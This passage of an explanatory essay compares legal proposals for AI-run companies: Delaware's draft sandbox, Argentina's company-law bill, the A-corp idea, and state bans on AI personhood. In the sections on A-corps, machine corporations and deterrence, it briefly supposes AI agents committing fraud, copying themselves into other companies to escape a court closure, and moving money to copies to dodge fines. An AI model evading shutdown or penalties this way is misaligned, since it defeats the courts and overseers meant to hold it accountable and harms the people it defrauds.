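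Strangers to the company would learn much less about it than its counterparties would. The AI manager would have to document every action it took, and the member would have to keep the records for at least two years after the trial. But records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, presents this exemption as the main question about transparency. The committee could share the submitted records with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. A neighbour whose house was burned down by an AIC's lamp would probably have to sue before seeing any of the records.

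### The software's knowledge and the member's money

The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

These presumptions would settle much of what *Quoine* left unclear, because a claimant would no longer need to find a programmer with the relevant knowledge. Under the draft, if an AIC bought 300 lamps at a hundredth of the normal price, the seller could argue that the company knew the price was a mistake, because its agent could easily have worked that out. If only the software read a customer's email about a smoking lamp, the company would still be presumed to know of the danger.

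The rule may go too far, because a large language model can derive an enormous number of facts if asked the right question, and a company could be presumed to know nearly all of them. A court might let the company rebut the presumption, but the draft does not explain how. The presumption also does not extend to the member, so it would not help to prove that any human knew about the lamp.

Unlike an ordinary Delaware LLC, an AIC would need enough capital for its line of business and would have to hold a minimum amount of cash or securities it could sell quickly. Its assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by at least that minimum. The secretary of state would set the figure, which the draft leaves blank.

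The member must pay in more whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the shop is an AIC and its wiring instructions cause the $2 million fire, leaving its liabilities nearly $2 million above its assets. Read literally, the draft requires the member to cover the shortfall, and the restaurant can sue to enforce that.

But another section protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts, including "by way of contribution", if the only ground for that liability is being the member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the sandbox, which suggests that the drafters did not intend a single accident to remove the shield. If so, they should say what the duty to add money covers, because it may be the most valuable protection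 in the draft.

Despite the shield, a member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it lets the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Treating software as a tool normally keeps its user liable, but under the draft a claimant could not hold a member liable just because the AIC was its tool or agent, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time.

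Even if the restaurant won a claim against the member, it could collect only from another company. It would then have to overcome the member's own limited liability before it could claim the shop owner's house. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, which helps at the start, but the draft does not clearly require them to stay that way.

Shutting down an AIC looks easier than collecting from it. The applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. The secretary of state, who would administer the sandbox, could suspend a trial immediately and order the company to dissolve on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the rules. These measures would not stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere, but they go further than what Delaware can require of an LLC whose owner has lost the password.

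### Why the draft is still a draft

On 19 November 2026 Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the proposal in Delaware's General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Because the proposal includes a $1,000 annual tax and new fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members in each house.

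Delaware has a financial interest in the idea. Taxes and fees from more than two million companies bring the state over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit". Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework with industry. In April, Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban called for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin.

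LoPucki's prediction of a race among states fits this eagerness, but not the content of the draft. The draft requires minimum capital, lets a committee refuse applicants and sets a tax more than three times the $300 an ordinary LLC pays. A state that wanted only to attract founders would be unlikely to add these terms.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a more radical plan to attract AI businesses to Argentina by deregulating AI, cutting taxes and letting machines manage companies. *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (Jaureguy, 2026) summarises the *Financial Times* article in which he described the plan. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the "non-human corporation" as an entity run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are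 optional.

The government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the 1972 companies law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), contains two forms that partly match Milei's description, the automated company and the DAO.

Any ordinary company counts as an automated company if it does business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no employees for its normal operations. It must declare this in its founding document and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is not a new kind of legal person, and it is liable with its own assets for any harm the software causes.

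It also needs administrators, who may be humans or legal entities. If an entity takes the post, it must appoint one human to carry out the duties permanently, and it is liable along with that human. The administrators may let AI make decisions, but under article 102 this does not limit their liability, and they must still configure the system and supervise its results.

Argentina's bill is considerably stricter than Delaware's draft, which would recognise the AI agent as manager and might leave the human representative only forwarding letters. In Argentina, a human would hold the manager's position and could be liable for neglecting it. The difference matters most when no human knew about the problem. Under the Argentine bill, the restaurant could argue that the administrator should have checked how the software wrote wiring instructions, but it would have to prove fault, because the bill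 rules out strict liability for administrators.

The DAO is closer to Milei's description. Its rules can run wholly or partly on code, and its members can hold their interests as digital tokens. Legal commentators quoted by The Next Web identified three humans in this part of the bill, but the text only partly supports their reading.

- **The legal representative** must be human. This person binds the DAO in every act that requires human intervention, but is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of power, or a breach of the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions.
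- **The promoter** signs the founding document and arranges the registration. The text requires a "person", without specifying a human as it does for the representative, so a company could apparently be the promoter.
- **The compliance officer** is necessary only if the DAO has to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit. One of the legal representatives must take the job, so it need not add another human.

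The promoter is a much weaker safeguard than The Next Web suggests. Its article reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and the subheading includes the phrase "a human on the hook for its debts". Article 262 makes the promoter liable only for obligations incurred in forming and registering the DAO, and releases the promoter from them once the DAO is registered. If the DAO sold a dangerous lamp a year later, having been its promoter would not make a person liable for the harm.

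The bill's articles on automated companies and DAOs do not allow AI agents to own a company with no shareholders, although The Next Web also states that they could. The bill defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to it, and it does not make an AI agent a person. A DAO's code must ensure that only identified members can acquire an interest, and must keep each interest linked to its holder's identity. Since the promoter need not be a member, a DAO might be able to register before anyone has bought a token, but it would then have no owners yet and would not belong to software.

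### Who could learn the names in Argentina

Argentina's bill would also make names easier to access than Delaware's. Anyone could consult a company's digital file at the public registry, without restriction or charge. The file would include the founding document, which names an ordinary company's founding members or a DAO's promoter and legal representative. Companies must also register their administrators. The lamp supplier could therefore find a responsible human in a few minutes, without a lawsuit.

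The people who later buy a DAO's tokens might not appear in this file. The code must keep track of them, and the DAO must be able to tell the authorities who its beneficial owners are. If somebody changes the code to remove the identification system, the DAO dissolves when that change is registered, though a dishonest group would presumably not register it.

The bill forbids people to lend their names as members of a company, and makes both the hidden member and the name-lender liable without limit if the company's assets run out. On paper, this deals with nominees better than anything in the Delaware draft, but it still depends on somebody discovering the arrangement.

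Congress has moved slowly on the bill. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it before a Senate committee in June, when critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The debate then stalled until the governing party revived it in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The bill had still not become law on 27 September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void. A separate proposal in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

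The government's bill would give legal personality to companies, as Argentine law already does, and let them use AI to operate, though ABC Color's article describes it as granting legal personality to AI. The experts' fear of impunity is better founded for DAOs, whose representatives can escape liability by following instructions written only by the software.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a similar kind of company in *How to Count AIs*, but they designed theirs to solve two problems of identification. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

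The first, which they call thin identity, is to find the human behind an AI's action. If an agent cheats a supplier, the supplier needs to know whose agent it was. An A-corp would help because the agent would act in the name of a registered company with human owners.

The second problem, thick identity, is working out which AI acted. This is easy with people, because each has one body. But the lamp shop might run 50 copies of the same model overnight, delete half of them by morning and replace the rest with a newer version. If one of them committed fraud, it would be hard to say which AI a court should penalise, or whether that AI still existed. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need an answer, because it cannot influence an AI's behaviour through rewards and penalties unless the same AI is there to receive them.

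Arbel and colleagues propose holding the company responsible, rather than the individual AIs. The AIs that run an A-corp need its money to pursue their goals, so they have a reason to keep out other AIs that would spend it on something else. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each A-corp would behave like a single agent with stable goals. A court could then fine the company without deciding which of the 50 copies was to blame, and the AIs in charge would have a reason to prevent further fraud.

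The solution to the first problem depends on the quality of the register. If a Delaware LLC could own an A-corp, the supplier still might not know which humans were behind it, so the law would have to require the names of humans and have somebody check them. It would also have to discourage people from dealing with agents that had no A-corp.

The solution to the second problem assumes that AIs would value the company's assets and could tell which other AIs shared their goals. An agent whose only instruction is to sell lamps this week might disregard what happens to the company next year. Still, the idea has a clear advantage over fining a human owner who could not have prevented the fraud, because it aims the penalty at whatever made the decision.

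### Hoel and Aguirre against machine corporations

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose such companies, which they call "machine corporations". They argue that company law restrains human businesses partly because humans are hard to duplicate and easy to frighten, and that neither is true of software.

Their objection about copying applies to whole companies as well as to the problem of identifying one agent among 50. A company run by software can be copied, along with its plans, contacts and way of doing business. Suppose a court closes an AI-run lamp company for selling dangerous goods. A human management team would have to start again with a damaged reputation and perhaps a ban on serving as directors. The software could already have a dozen similar companies trading under other names, and the judgment would not bind them.

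The objection about deterrence is that the law's strongest penalties do not work on software. A human director fears prison, disgrace and the loss of a career. A fine deters a machine corporation only if its software gives weight to money, and it has little effect if the software can move the money to a copy of itself beforehand. The Next Web reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related point about Argentina's bill. In his view, removing a clearly accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent.

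Hoel and Aguirre would require an identifiable human to really control every company, which is stricter than what any registry discussed so far requires. Delaware's member representative would not satisfy this requirement, because that person need not control anything. A British director who approves whatever the software proposes would probably also fail. An Argentine administrator who actually supervised the system might pass.

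Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not solved the problem of paid stand-ins, which is serious because ordinary companies already use nominees in the same way. Such a law would also have to define real control. The owner of the lamp shop could switch off the agent but might not understand why it chose a supplier, and could not review every decision. The ability to stop the agent and change its instructions seems a reasonable minimum, because a regulator could test it by asking the human to do both.

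The law would also need to limit how many companies one person can count as controlling, since one person might really control three small shops but hardly 400. Unless other countries adopted the same law, a machine corporation formed abroad could still sell to customers at home, so the law would have to cover foreign companies that traded there.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have taken an apparently simpler approach and passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Under Utah's statute, government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" a list of things that includes AI, animals, plants, land and bodies of water. The other items on the list suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as they were about AI.

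Utah's law probably does not reach an ordinary company run by software. Suppose the shop's owner forms Harbour Lamps as a Utah LLC and lets the agent make every decision. When the state accepts the filing, it recognises the LLC as a person, but not the software, which still cannot own a lamp or sign a lease for itself. North Dakota's law is clearer on this point, because its definition of a person includes organisations but excludes AI.

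An opponent of such companies could argue that a memberless LLC that obeyed software in everything would in effect make the software a legal person, and that courts should look at how the company works rather than its legal form. The argument has some force, because Bayern intended that effect. But the statutes against AI personhood do not mention who manages a company, and a judge would be reluctant to dissolve a validly formed LLC because AI appears, along with the weather, on a list of things that cannot be legal persons.

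A Delaware AIC that did business in Utah would be a closer case, because Delaware's draft calls the AI manager a person for some purposes. A Utah court could refuse to call the manager a person and still treat the AIC as a company, which would leave the company's contracts and debts unchanged.

A later proposal, Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company, and legislators in Missouri have proposed similar limits. The Ohio bill would cover Delaware's AI managers, which Utah's law does not. It might not stop an LLC from appointing a human manager who simply adopts the software's decisions.

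The Ohio bill would also bar AI from owning property and attribute assets connected with an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for it. This mostly restates existing law, but it could discourage people from arguing that bitcoin belongs to nobody when only the software has the key.

### A target to sue or a human to deter

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a recognised company gives injured people "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Milei has made a similar argument in reply to critics, saying that regulators could deal more easily with a named structure than with software operating out of sight. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI commission, told a June meeting that agents are already making transactions, with no clear party accountable when these go wrong.

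The best reply is that the law usually gives claimants someone to sue already, namely the person who owns the agent or was careless with it. Creating a company shields that person behind a new defendant, often a poorer one. Claimants do have no one to sue when software has no owner or nobody can find the owner. But whoever released such software has little reason to apply to Delaware's committee, prove that they have capital and swear that they can switch it off, so the sandbox would mostly attract people whom claimants could have found anyway.

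The Delaware draft still has some value to claimants. An AIC would have to keep cash in reserve, record what its agent did and accept a presumption about what the agent knew. An ordinary LLC run by the same software has none of these duties. Their value to claimants is a good reason to regulate companies that rely on AI agents, but a weaker one for giving the owners extra protection from liability, since a legislature could impose the same duties on existing LLCs.

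Harari, Hoel and Aguirre, by contrast, fear that such companies leave no human for punishment to deter. Supporters can answer that limited liability and the need to prove a guilty mind already protect an owner who never looks at the software. The prospect of losing money can also deter people without the threat of prison. A member who stands to lose $500,000 of capital has a strong reason to test the agent before it starts trading, and if Arbel and colleagues are right, the agent would learn to protect the company's money.

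That answer works for losses smaller than the capital. Beyond that point, the member loses nothing more, so a business with a small chance of causing a huge loss may still look profitable. Human directors can make the same calculation, but they also have to think about prosecution and their own reputations. Software that had learned to maximise profit might account only for the possible loss of the capital.

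The two sides are closer on the details than their slogans suggest. Delaware's draft already requires the applicant to be able to terminate the agent, but an applicant is a company, and the draft does not specify which person would do it. If it gave the member representative that power, and a personal duty to use it when the agent became dangerous, the freelance assistant would probably decline the role.
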